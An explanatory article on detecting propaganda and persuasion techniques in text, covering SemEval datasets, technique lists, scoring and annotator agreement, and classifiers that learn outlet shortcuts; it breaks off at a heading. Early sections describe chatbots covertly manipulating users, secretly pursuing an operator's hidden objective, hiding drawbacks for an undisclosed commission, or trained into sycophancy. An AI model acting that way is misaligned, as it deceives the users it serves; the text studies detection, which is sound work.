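# Detecting propaganda and persuasion techniques in text, and what it implies for detecting manipulation by AI systems

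## What is a persuasion technique, and why look for one in a chatbot's output?

A persuasion technique is a named rhetorical device that a writer or speaker uses to influence an audience. Common examples are loaded language, flag-waving and appeals to fear. Since 2017, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built software that flags propaganda and, in later versions, identifies the techniques in it. They started with news, so earlier papers use the term "propaganda techniques". Later work covers social media posts, memes, dialogue and chatbot replies.

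An example from SemEval, an annual series of public competitions in language analysis, gives an idea of what such software returns. It is an American news article about Senator Joe Manchin, who complained that his fellow Democrats had refused to applaud President Trump's State of the Union speech. The headline begins "Manchin says Democrats acted like babies at the SOTU". Further down, the writer laments how "stupid and petty" Washington has become and counts Manchin among the few Democrats in the chamber who did not look as though Trump had killed their grandmother. The organisers' annotation includes these labels:

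| Fragment | Technique |
|---|---|
| "babies" | Name calling or labelling |
| "stupid and petty" | Loaded language |
| "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" | Exaggeration or minimisation |
| "killed his grandma" | Loaded language |

A detector returns this information as a technique and its position in the text, such as "name calling, characters 34 to 40". Each marked stretch of characters is called a span, and one span may lie inside another, as the last two rows show. Where a span begins and ends is partly a matter of judgment. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) uses the same article as an illustration but marks "stupid" and "petty" as two separate spans. The labels don't show whether the article is accurate, whether its publisher was running a campaign, or whether a reader was misled.

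### Propaganda, persuasion and manipulation

The word "propaganda" dates from the seventeenth century, when it referred to spreading the Catholic faith in the New World, and it soon became pejorative. In 1938 the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American body, defined it as opinion or action deliberately designed to influence others towards predetermined ends. This definition requires an agenda, but the content can be true. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point in separating propaganda from disinformation. Disinformation is false and meant to harm, whereas propaganda may be true or false and its aim may be harmful, harmless or even good. The survey gives Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at the United Nations as an example with a good aim. It also concedes that software working from a single text can detect rhetorical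 devices but not the intent behind a campaign. To identify intent, an analyst has to look beyond the text, for instance at which accounts spread the message and whether they act together.

Persuasion is any attempt to influence what someone believes or does, and much of it is unobjectionable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), describes rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals, uses relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny.

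Manipulation influences people covertly or bypasses their judgement in some other way. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that it is hidden influence: the manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target does not know this and could not easily find out. People who discover it afterwards feel played. Coercion, by contrast, is usually obvious to the person being coerced.

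The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main difficulty with defining manipulation as hidden influence. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, but they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that the person laying on the guilt is usually trying to do it covertly and failing. Other philosophers say that the intention is hidden rather than the influence, or drop secrecy and define manipulation as trickery or as pressure short of coercion. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is also inadequate. Taken strictly, that definition fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined and excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulative. Researchers studying AI systems mostly use a loose combination of these ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example,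 contrasts influence without a person's full awareness or understanding with honest argument that leaves the person authentically endorsing the new belief.

These distinctions don't match the list of techniques, which is a problem for a detector. A chatbot that tells a smoker that cigarettes may well kill them appeals to fear, but openly and with good reason. Another might recommend a savings product in calm, accurate sentences and leave out the drawbacks because its operator earns an undisclosed commission. The second reply is much closer to manipulation, though it may contain no loaded words.

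### Why anyone wants a detector for chatbots

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of OpenAI's ChatGPT at more than 700 million, almost a tenth of the world's population. A slant in one chatbot's advice can therefore spread widely, and an operator can introduce one with a few lines of hidden instructions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. Participants who saw on-screen notices naming and explaining the chatbot's tactics during the conversation moved 78% less towards that objective than those who saw none. The notices also disclosed the hidden incentives, so the result does not isolate the effect of labelling techniques, but it does give a reason to want such labels.

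The slant can come from training rather than from an operator. Developers commonly have people compare candidate replies, then train the chatbot to produce more of the kind they prefer. People can prefer a reply because it flatters them or sounds surer than it should. Smith and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn that this process can reward agreeable and sycophantic replies even though nobody asked for them, which makes the source of the influence especially hard for users to recognise. Developers would like to catch such habits before release, when they have no affected users to study and can observe mainly the model's own behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues note that if manipulative wording reliably went together with changed minds, counting it could serve as an early measure of risk.

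### Finding and naming

Detection works at three levels. At document level, software labels a whole article as propaganda or not. This is the oldest form and takes the least work, but it doesn't show which part of the article contains the propaganda. At sentence or paragraph level, the software decides whether each one contains any technique, or lists the techniques in it. The 2023 SemEval competition worked this way. For the Manchin article, the correct answer was name calling in the headline, a false dilemma in the next paragraph, and loaded language and exaggeration in the one after that. At span level, the software marks the exact characters where a technique appears.

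Labeling spans instead of whole sentences is useful partly because a user can inspect a highlighted phrase and disagree with it. Spans also fit the length of the techniques better. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a news corpus in which the average marked fragment has 47 characters and the average sentence about 112. Length varies widely by technique. Loaded language typically takes up about 24 characters, a word or a short phrase, while casting doubt on someone or appealing to an authority takes more than 120. A sentence label is therefore too coarse for loaded language, but may be about right for the other two.

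Span-level work has two steps. Span identification finds every stretch of text that contains a technique, and technique classification then names the technique from a fixed list. *ProBel* (2026), in its review of the field, describes lists of 14 to 23 techniques. Some systems do both steps at once, as in *Experiments in Detecting Persuasion Techniques in the News* (2019), which defines a task where the software must return each span with its label.

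The 2020 competition tested finding a technique and naming it as separate steps. For the naming step, the organisers gave teams spans that human annotators had already marked, so a good score means only that a system can name a technique once somebody has found it. In use, a detector has to find the techniques itself. If it finds half of them and names 60% of those correctly, it correctly labels only 30% of the techniques in the text.

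### Scoring a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its output with gold labels, the final labels human annotators settled on. Suppose a collection of texts contains 90 cases of loaded language and 10 of straw man, which means refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view. A detector produces the following results.

| | True cases | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
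|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 90 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Straw man | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both pooled | 100 | 70 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 54 of 60 for loaded language. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 54 of 90. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

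which lies closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would. The formula prevents a detector from scoring well on scarce techniques by flagging everything, which gives perfect recall and dismal precision. For spans, competition organisers usually adapt the measure to give part credit for overlap, so that a system which marks "stupid" where the annotators marked "stupid and petty" still earns something.

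There are two ways to compute a single F1 score across several techniques. Micro F1 pools all the cases and comes to 0.65 here. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the techniques, giving each equal weight, and comes to 0.41. The detector is nearly useless on straw men, and only the macro score makes that clear. SemEval ranked teams on technique labels by micro F1 in 2020 and 2023. In 2020, when the software gave each marked span exactly one label, micro F1 was the same as accuracy, the share of spans labeled correctly. Real collections are also more lopsided than the table. The 2019 news corpus has 2,547 instances of loaded language and 15 of straw man.

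Whether false flags or missed cases matter more depends on the use. A developer screening a model before release may accept many false flags to miss few real cases. False flags do more harm in a live conversation. Smith and colleagues point out that badly calibrated warnings can make people distrust AI advice in general.

### Agreement beyond chance

All of these scores are calculated as if the gold labels were correct, so it matters whether different people would have produced the same labels. Counting how often two annotators agree can be a badly misleading way to check this. The computational linguist Ron Artstein describes a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the category of interest. If two annotators each marked 200 with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text, because neither of them marked the rest.

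Annotation researchers therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would give. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, does this directly. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same idea from the side of disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also copes with more than two annotators and with gaps in the data. On both scales 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Values below 0 mean that the annotators agree less often than chance predicts.

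*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 or 1 and agree on six. Of their 20 answers, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1. Pairing those answers at random would produce disagreement about 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen disagree 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which is barely better than chance.

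The usual advice is to aim for an alpha of 0.8 and to treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. James reports criticism that such fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, and notes that gamma, a related measure for annotators who must choose both the span and the label, has no standard scale of interpretation. A low figure is still a reason to be wary of any classifier trained on the labels, but it doesn't show whether the guidelines were vague, the annotators were poorly trained or the question was open to honest disagreement.

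High agreement between annotators would show that they apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels identify what is wrong with a reply. Two annotators can agree that a reply contains an appeal to authority when nothing is wrong with it. This is a concern for chatbots because the lists of techniques came from the study of human propagandists. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that language models persuade mainly through logic and evidence, while people rely on emotion and social pressure. Labels made for human propaganda may therefore not identify what is wrong in a chatbot's reply.

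## Where did the lists of techniques come from, and what do they leave out?

Several of the labels in today's detectors predate computing. "How to Detect Propaganda", an article from November 1937, lists seven devices. It appears in the first volume of bulletins from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938), a New York body that taught Americans to recognise propaganda.

| Device | What the propagandist does | Example from the bulletin |
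|---|---|---|
| Name calling | Attaches a bad name to a person or idea so that people reject it unexamined | "Heretic", "Red" |
| Glittering generalities | Attaches a "virtue word" so that people accept it unexamined | "Social justice", "the right to work" |
| Transfer | Borrows the prestige of something people revere | A cartoon in which Uncle Sam disapproves of spending on unemployment relief |
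| Testimonial | Has someone vouch for a product or policy | A smoker who praises a brand of cigarette |
| Plain folks | Poses as an ordinary person | A candidate who pitches hay and goes fishing |
| Card stacking | Omits facts, distorts them, lies or changes the subject | A publicity build-up that turns a mediocre candidate into an intellectual titan |
| Bandwagon | Urges people to follow the crowd | "Vote for our candidate. He's sure to win." |

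The article carried no byline. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, shows from the Institute's records that Clyde Miller wrote it. Miller was a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, and he took the material from his lectures. An earlier version had six devices. It lacked plain folks and called transfer "flag waving", a name that later lists use for a separate technique.

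Miller founded the Institute in 1937 with Edward Filene, a department-store owner who paid for it. In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) finds that their aims differed from the start. Filene believed that newspaper publishers and bankers were turning the public against President Roosevelt's New Deal. He warned Miller that he would limit his contributions if the work was largely "scientific" instead of a way to beat dangerous propaganda. Filene died a month before the first bulletin appeared.

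The Institute defined propaganda by its deliberate attempt to influence people, so the definition included propaganda for good causes. Miller's first draft was broader and concluded that anyone who expresses an opinion is a propagandist. The historian Charles Beard, a member of the board, wrote in the margin, "My God—So is science then!" The published version distinguished the propagandist, who tries to put something across, from the scientist, who tries to find out what is true. The devices helped readers notice propaganda. As a separate step, readers were to judge it good or bad by whether it served democratic principles.

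### What critics made of the seven devices

The list spread quickly. Sproule reports an estimate that a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years, and pupils at a high school in the Bronx wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices". Specialists were less impressed. Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, called the approach "superficial and unscientific" and denied that anyone could remove the propaganda from a text and keep the truth. The sociologist William Garber objected in 1942 that taking a statement apart does not necessarily lead to understanding it.

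Some of the doubts came from inside the Institute. Its president, Hadley Cantril, worried in 1938 that it was wearing the seven devices "to a frazzle". Beard thought the useful questions were who was spreading a doctrine, who was paying for it and who expected to gain. A list of devices still cannot answer those questions. According to Bauer, the Institute itself moved toward them, and by early 1939 its bulletins were mostly case studies of particular campaigns, with little labelling.

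Critics also complained that the devices could not separate good propaganda from bad. As war approached, the columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who suspected every warning about Hitler. Bauer himself objects that the Institute equated its progressive politics with democracy and treated disagreement as a symptom of propaganda. The Institute closed in 1942, officially because opponents of the war effort might misuse detached analysis, though Miller said it had simply run out of money.

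By then, social scientists had lost interest in the seven devices, for reasons that also matter for software. Sproule notes that the categories plainly overlapped, which made them useless for counting how often each occurred in text. Experimenters also found that knowing the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes.

### From seven devices to 23 techniques

When computer scientists took up the subject, they had no agreed list of techniques. Miller listed seven devices, Anthony Weston's guide to argument listed at least 24, and Wikipedia's article on the subject listed 69 in May 2019. The totals differ partly because some authors use one broad definition where others use several narrow ones. For their 2019 news corpus, Da San Martino and colleagues selected 18 techniques from such sources, choosing ones that occur in journalism and that an annotator could recognise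 without looking anything up.

Da San Martino and colleagues cut their list to 14 techniques for the 2020 SemEval competition because some were too rare for a classifier to learn. The 2019 corpus had 48 red herrings, 17 bandwagons and even fewer straw men. They merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism because all three divert attention from the real argument. They merged bandwagon with *reductio ad Hitlerum*, which condemns an idea because a hated group likes it, since both rely on who else holds a view. They dropped obfuscation, which had 17 cases, because it fitted no other category. These mergers made the competition easier to run but the labels less informative. "Everyone is doing it" encourages readers to accept an idea and "the Nazis did it" encourages them to reject one, but a system trained on the 14 labels puts both in the same category.

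*SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) restored all 18 techniques for a competition on memes and added four: smears and glittering generalities, which applied to both text and pictures, and transfer and appeals to strong emotion, which applied only to pictures. Glittering generalities and transfer were among the Institute's devices but had been absent from the news lists.

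The 2023 competition returned to news, in several languages. *SemEval-2023 Task 3* (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2023) groups 23 techniques into six categories. Eighteen are from the 2019 list, some under new names, and five were added.

| Group | Technique | Short definition |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on reputation | Name calling or labelling | Pinning an insulting or flattering label on a person, group or thing |
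| | Guilt by association | Linking the target to something the audience despises |
| | Casting doubt | Questioning the target's credibility or competence instead of the argument |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy (new) | Accusing the target of inconsistency or double standards |
| | Questioning the reputation (new) | Making strong negative claims about the target's character or morals |
| Justification | Flag-waving | Defending an idea through pride in a nation or other group, or its benefit to that group |
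| | Appeal to authority | Resting a claim on the standing of its source |
| | Appeal to popularity | Defending an idea because everyone agrees or nobody objects |
| | Appeal to values (new) | Tying an idea to something the audience holds dear, such as tradition or freedom |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Using dread or dislike to promote or reject an idea |
| Distraction | Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of the opponent's view |
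| | Red herring | Bringing in an irrelevant topic |
| | Whataboutism | Meeting criticism with a counter-accusation |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Naming one cause where there are several |
| | False dilemma or no choice | Offering two options, or one, where there are more |
| | Consequential oversimplification (new) | Claiming without proof that one step will set off a chain of bad or good results |
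| Call | Slogan | A brief, striking phrase |
| | Conversation killer | A phrase that discourages further thought or discussion |
| | Appeal to time (new) | Arguing that the moment to act has come |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Words with a strong emotional charge |
| | Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Deliberately unclear words |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem larger or smaller than it is |
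| | Repetition | Repeating a word or message in the hope that it will persuade |

Stefanovitch and Piskorski (2023) explain in *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* that the five new techniques were added because they appeared often in news articles. Two of them resemble techniques in the meme list: questioning the reputation is similar to smears, and appeal to values is similar to glittering generalities. The organisers also replaced some traditional names because annotators kept misunderstanding simple ideas with odd names. For example, "bandwagon" became "appeal to popularity". The *Persuasion Technique Taxonomy used in the Shared Task*, from a later competition on Slavic languages, adds false equivalence and appeal to pity, for a total of 25 techniques.

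The group a technique belongs to determines what an annotator has to find. A justification needs both a claim and an appeal that supports it, so a frightening word alone is not an appeal to fear. *News Categorization, Framing and Persuasion Techniques*, the annotators' handbook by Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023), gives two examples. If an article quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that Russia must act because Ukrainian forces will otherwise invade it, the passage is an appeal to fear. If the writer says that Putin is using fear to justify the war, the passage is an attack on Putin's reputation. Software that relies on fear-related words would treat the two passages alike.

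Annotators could also mark a passage as "other" when it seemed persuasive but matched no label. They did so in less than 3% of cases, which suggests that the 23 labels cover most of the persuasion that people notice in news while following the rules. We can infer little from this figure about persuasion that the rules kept them from marking.

### Judging from the text alone

Requiring that a label be judgeable from the text alone lets annotators work through an article without first settling the facts, and lets a classifier work from the same article they had. Da San Martino and colleagues left out card stacking because an annotator would have to compare several sources to identify it. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had earlier called it the hardest device to detect, either because propagandists do it skilfully or because readers lack the information to expose the lie.

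Card stacking survives only in part in the modern lists. The Institute's description of the device included overemphasis and red herrings, which both have labels today, but the lists have no label for leaving things out or saying things that are false. Suppose a drug company writes that nine out of ten patients felt better within a week of taking its tablets, but doesn't mention that nine out of ten patients on a placebo felt better too. A rival firm writes the same sentence about a trial that never took place. An annotator who follows the rules marks neither sentence, even though the first misleads by omission and the second is a lie.

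By 2023 the rule had become stricter. Piskorski and colleagues forbid annotators to use outside knowledge, warn them not to confuse the task with fact-checking and tell them to leave doubtful passages unmarked. Annotators with a background in journalism or media analysis found this hard. Some labelled a passage as simplification because it left out relevant information, but the label requires a specific pattern of reasoning, such as "Y came after X, therefore X was the only cause of Y". Under the handbook's definitions, these were mistakes to be corrected through better training. But the omissions these annotators noticed are important for detecting manipulation, and they had no way to record them.

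Some of the techniques that were kept still break the rule, because they can't be judged from the text alone. A dilemma is false only if other options exist, and an argument is a straw man only if it distorts what the opponent said. The 2020 organisers' example of exaggeration or minimisation is a report that Donald Trump called the coronavirus risk to Americans "very low". Whether that minimises the risk depends on how high it was. Annotators who know this are using outside knowledge, and those who don't can only go by how the sentence sounds. Classifiers are then trained on labels that reflect both the wording and facts the text doesn't state.

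The other selection rule, that a technique must occur in journalism, has narrower effects, but they matter for chatbots. A news article addresses thousands of strangers and cannot adapt to any of them. None of the 23 labels covers nagging or flattering the reader, although the Institute had mentioned flattery in its account of the bandwagon. Plain folks has also disappeared, though a chatbot that presents itself as the user's friend does something similar. Researchers who study dialogue and chatbots have had to draw up their own lists.

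### Where the labels overlap

The complaint that the seven devices overlapped also applies to later lists. Piskorski and colleagues describe a straw man as a type of red herring, a conversation killer as a form of loaded language, and both appeal to hypocrisy and questioning the reputation as types of casting doubt. They allow annotators to put several labels on one passage. "Either we go to war or we will perish" is both an appeal to fear and a false dilemma, and marking both loses nothing, but overlap becomes a problem when two labels compete for the same feature of the text.

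Whataboutism is the clearest example of a definition that changed. In the 2019 list, it meant discrediting an opponent by accusing them of hypocrisy without answering their argument. In 2023 the organisers split it into appeal to hypocrisy, where the accusation stays on the same topic, and whataboutism, where it changes the topic. Telling someone who urges you to eat less meat that they drive a large SUV is now an appeal to hypocrisy, because eating meat and driving an SUV both affect a person's carbon footprint. Answering criticism of a country's human rights record by bringing up slavery in the United States is whataboutism.

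Where the line falls depends on how broadly one defines the topic, and the handbook's own examples are questionable. For instance, the handbook labels as whataboutism the remark that a president who "wasn't even elected" cannot handle a crisis. The official definition of whataboutism still mentions hypocrisy, but the remark accuses nobody of it, and an annotator could just as well label it "casting doubt".

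Loaded language and name calling are easier to separate by definition than in practice. Name calling characterises a person or thing, usually with a noun or an adjective, while loaded language can be any emotionally charged wording. SemEval's annotators marked "stupid and petty" as loaded language in the article about Senator Manchin, but the phrase also characterises something, the way things have become in Washington. Stefanovitch and Piskorski found that annotators confused loaded language with other labels more often than they confused any other technique, and most often with name calling.

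Scoring only the six groups would not avoid such disputes for these two pairs, because the members of each pair belong to different groups. Appeal to hypocrisy is an attack on reputation, while whataboutism is a distraction. Name calling is also an attack on reputation, while loaded language is a kind of manipulative wording.

### Fallacies, and techniques in honest texts

Many of the labels also appear in lists of fallacies, which are errors in reasoning. Edgar Dale, a member of the Institute's board, already made this connection when he praised Miller for reducing complicated fallacies to terms that a fourteen-year-old could understand. Stefanovitch and Piskorski observe that research on fallacies and research on persuasion techniques use largely the same categories under different names and in different arrangements.

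Persuasion techniques and fallacies are nevertheless different. A fallacy, such as a straw man or a false dilemma, gives reasons that do not support its conclusion. Slogans and loaded language need not contain any reasoning at all, and Piskorski and colleagues define the groups they belong to as text that is not an argument. Appeal to authority covers good reasoning as well as bad. One example in the handbook cites the biologist Richard Dawkins on evolution, and another cites the tennis player Serena Williams on foreign policy. Both get the same label, although only Dawkins is an authority on the subject. The handbook does exempt the ordinary naming of a source. The label applies only when the writer uses the authority's standing to persuade, which an annotator has to judge from the tone.

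A text can therefore be correctly labelled as using a technique and still be true and fair. The handbook states explicitly that a claim known to be true may still contain a technique. The organisers illustrate appeal to time with Martin Luther King's 1963 speech in Washington, where he said that now was the time to "make real the promises of democracy". The 2020 list had already included the "I have a dream" passage from the same speech as an example of repetition. King was describing a real injustice, and he was open about what he wanted and why.

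The same goes for a pharmacy's letter that truthfully tells customers to stop taking a contaminated batch of tablets today because the tablets can destroy the liver. The letter is both an appeal to fear and an appeal to time, so a detector that reproduced the official labels perfectly would flag it, but would not flag the drug company's sentence about its nine out of ten patients.

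## Can a detector learn propaganda from the reputation of news outlets?

Marking techniques phrase by phrase takes trained annotators and a lot of time. The first large propaganda detectors avoided this work by using existing ratings of whole news outlets. For example, volunteers at Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent organisation, rate outlets for political bias, factual accuracy and propaganda. Researchers choose outlets with clear ratings, download thousands of their articles, and give each article its outlet's rating. They then train a classifier to predict that rating from the text. Computer scientists call this distant supervision, because nobody reads the articles to label them.

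Some of these labels are bound to be wrong. Da San Martino and colleagues point out that outlets with a reputation for objectivity sometimes publish articles that push an editorial agenda. Outlets with poor reputations also publish sound articles. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a Daily Mail report that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was sound and much like the coverage on highly rated sites, but it was labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check gave the newspaper a low rating for factual reporting.

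A more serious problem is that a classifier can learn to recognise the outlet instead of the propaganda.

### The outlet shortcut

In an early example, *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The trusted articles came from Gigaword, an archive of news agency reports. The others came from seven websites, two of which the magazine US News & World Report classed as propagandist. That makes eight sources, or eleven if you count Gigaword's four contributors separately.

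In the training data, each of the three untrusted classes came from a single website. All the propaganda came from Activist Report, so the data gave no way to distinguish the features of propaganda from the habits of that site. The classifier gave a weight to each word and each sequence of two or three words, and it counted "truth", "freedom", "vaccines", "syria" and "youtube" as signs of propaganda. "Truth" and "freedom" may well appear in propaganda elsewhere, but the other three probably reflect the site's topics and its reliance on video clips.

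The classifier reached an F1 of 0.91 on new articles from the sources used in training and 0.65 on articles from other sources, still far better than the 0.26 expected from guessing.

An invented example shows how such a gap can arise. Two propagandist outlets, the Lantern and the Beacon, and two ordinary newspapers, the Courier and the Gazette, contribute 100 articles each. Every Lantern article ends with an advertisement for gold coins, and every Beacon article ends with an appeal for donations. The classifier learns to label articles as propaganda if they have one of these endings and it appeared in the training data, and to label all others as ordinary news. Researchers can test it with a random split, in which every outlet supplies both training and test articles, or with a split by outlet, in which the test articles come from outlets that supplied no training articles.

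| | Training articles | Test articles | Correct labels | Propaganda found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80 from each outlet | 20 from each outlet | 80 of 80 | 40 of 40 |
| Split by outlet | All from the Lantern and the Courier | All from the Beacon and the Gazette | 100 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

The classifier has learned nothing about propaganda in either case, but only the second test reveals it.

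### Style and words on unfamiliar outlets

*Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues, 2019) introduced QProp, a corpus of 51,294 articles that records the source of each, so the data can be split by outlet. Ten outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers propagandist supplied 5,737 of the articles, and 94 others supplied the remaining 45,557. Four of the ten supplied more than three quarters of the propaganda.

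The team compared several kinds of features using the same simple classifier. Two of these were word n-grams (single words and sequences of two or three words) and character trigrams (sequences of three characters, which can include spaces and punctuation). Other features measured readability, vocabulary richness, and the number of words from lists such as swear words or hedges. A ready-made set called NELA added 130 measures of properties such as sentiment, complexity and moral language.

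The best combination reached an F1 of 0.829, which later papers quote. This score comes from a random split, with every outlet in both the training and test data. For a stricter test, the team trained on five of the propagandist outlets and 47 of the others, and tested on the remaining outlets.

| Features | F1, same outlets in training and test | F1, unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 0.76 | 0.45 |
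| Character trigrams | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| NELA | 0.51 | 0.47 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the second test left fewer articles and only half the propagandist outlets for training, but word n-grams clearly lost the most. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues argue that this is because words mainly capture an outlet's topics, whereas character trigrams pick up prefixes, suffixes and punctuation, which depend less on the subject. Removing word n-grams from the full feature set even raised F1 on unseen outlets from 0.53 to 0.66.

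The paper concludes that models of style and readability "always outperform" those based on words, but its own results don't support a claim that strong. Readability alone scored 0.215 on QProp, barely above the 0.20 that a program would get by flagging every article. On Rashkin and colleagues' four classes, word n-grams scored 0.69 on unseen outlets and character trigrams scored 0.64. Character trigrams had scored 0.97 on familiar outlets in the same dataset, so their score also fell further than that of word n-grams. This is not very surprising, since researchers use character trigrams to work out who wrote an anonymous text, and a feature that identifies authors can presumably identify outlets too.

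Training on a wider range of outlets helped more consistently. With one propagandist outlet in the training data, character trigrams averaged 0.35 on unseen outlets. With five, they reached 0.64, although more outlets also meant more articles.

### Stronger models

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of English, to recognise unreliable news, a broader category than propaganda. Each article's label again came from its outlet. RoBERTa labelled 96.9% of articles correctly in a random split but averaged 80.4% on outlets that were not in its training data. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy also depended heavily on which outlets were in the test set, ranging from below 60% to above 90% across five splits. They found that the model did best on sites resembling those it had trained on.

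They then shuffled the ratings among the outlets, so that "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything, and repeated the random split. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%, which it could only have done by recognising which outlet an article came from. A high score in a random split is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything more than that, although RoBERTa may also have used other cues when the labels were real.

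Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the same weakness in another collection, a popular "fake news" corpus in which all the genuine articles come from Reuters. Removing the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered a simple classifier's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98, and deleting the thousand most predictive words still left it at 0.93. The classifier was relying on house style as a whole. "Said" and the names of weekdays marked the Reuters articles, while "video" and "featured image" marked the fake ones.

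Verma also compared a simple classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of RoBERTa. DistilBERT did better when the articles were split at random into training and test sets, but worse when the test articles came from different topics and sections. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the simple classifier. A more capable model may just be better at exploiting the shortcut. All the models did little better than chance on a separate set of political claims. These claims averaged 18 words, while the news articles averaged 415, so the difference in length may explain part of the failure.

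Neither study found that testing on later articles exposed the problem. An outlet's style changes little in a year or two, so a classifier can still recognise it.

Persuasion techniques should carry over from one outlet to another better than vocabulary does, so counting them might help a detector. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, using articles from mainstream newspapers and from propaganda sites founded after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. RoBERTa had earlier separated the two groups with 99.7% accuracy, which the team considered suspiciously high. They built a simpler classifier and gave it counts of 23 techniques, along with each article's genre and topic. On unseen outlets it reached an F1 of 0.88, while a version that used only the text found no propaganda.

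Judging by the scores, about 79% of the test articles were propaganda, so a program that flagged every article would have reached 0.89. The result is therefore weaker support for technique labels than it looks, and it remains unclear whether technique counts help on new outlets.

In *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had people label 30,000 tweets, most of them about the war in Ukraine, as propaganda or not. Models trained on an older dataset, with labels based on who had posted each tweet, did no better than chance at ranking propaganda above other tweets. Models trained on the human labels ranked a randomly chosen propaganda tweet above a randomly chosen non-propaganda tweet 92% of the time. The older dataset contained different tweets, so its labels may not be the only reason for the gap.

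### What outlet labels are good for

Researchers still use outlet labels widely. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) draws on several collections of news articles, and all but two label each article with the political leaning of its outlet. The main reason is that labeling by outlet takes less work. Nobody had to read QProp's 51,294 articles to label them, whereas the span-level corpus from the same year needed six expert annotators.

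The labels also reflect real differences between articles. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), an earlier study by Faye's group, annotators reliably told articles from propaganda sites apart from mainstream ones. Political leaning seems to follow the outlet even more closely. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) describes a corpus of 34,737 individually labelled articles, about 97% of which matched their publisher's leaning. But accurate labels don't remove the shortcut. A classifier that only recognised outlets would be right about 97% of the time on this corpus, so training would do little to make it learn anything else.

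Some training methods try to counteract this. One teaches a model to treat articles with the same leaning as similar even when they come from different outlets. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) reports sizable gains from this method when tested on outlets absent from the training data.

A detector trained on outlet labels is probably best used to rank articles, because a reader deciding what to look at first can tolerate some mistakes. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues' website grouped articles about the same event and sorted them into five levels by score. Two reports on the 2018 meeting between Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Helsinki scored 0.28 and 0.32, and an opinion column on its aftermath scored 0.95. *Tanbih* (2019), a news site that used a classifier trained on the same corpus, attached labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely" propaganda.

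Such a score reflects how much an article resembles those from propagandist outlets, but readers could easily mistake it for the amount of propaganda in the article. An automatic genre classifier labeled more than three quarters of the propaganda articles that Faye and colleagues studied as opinion pieces, so an article might score high partly because it is an opinion piece.

### Labelling chatbot replies by their prompt

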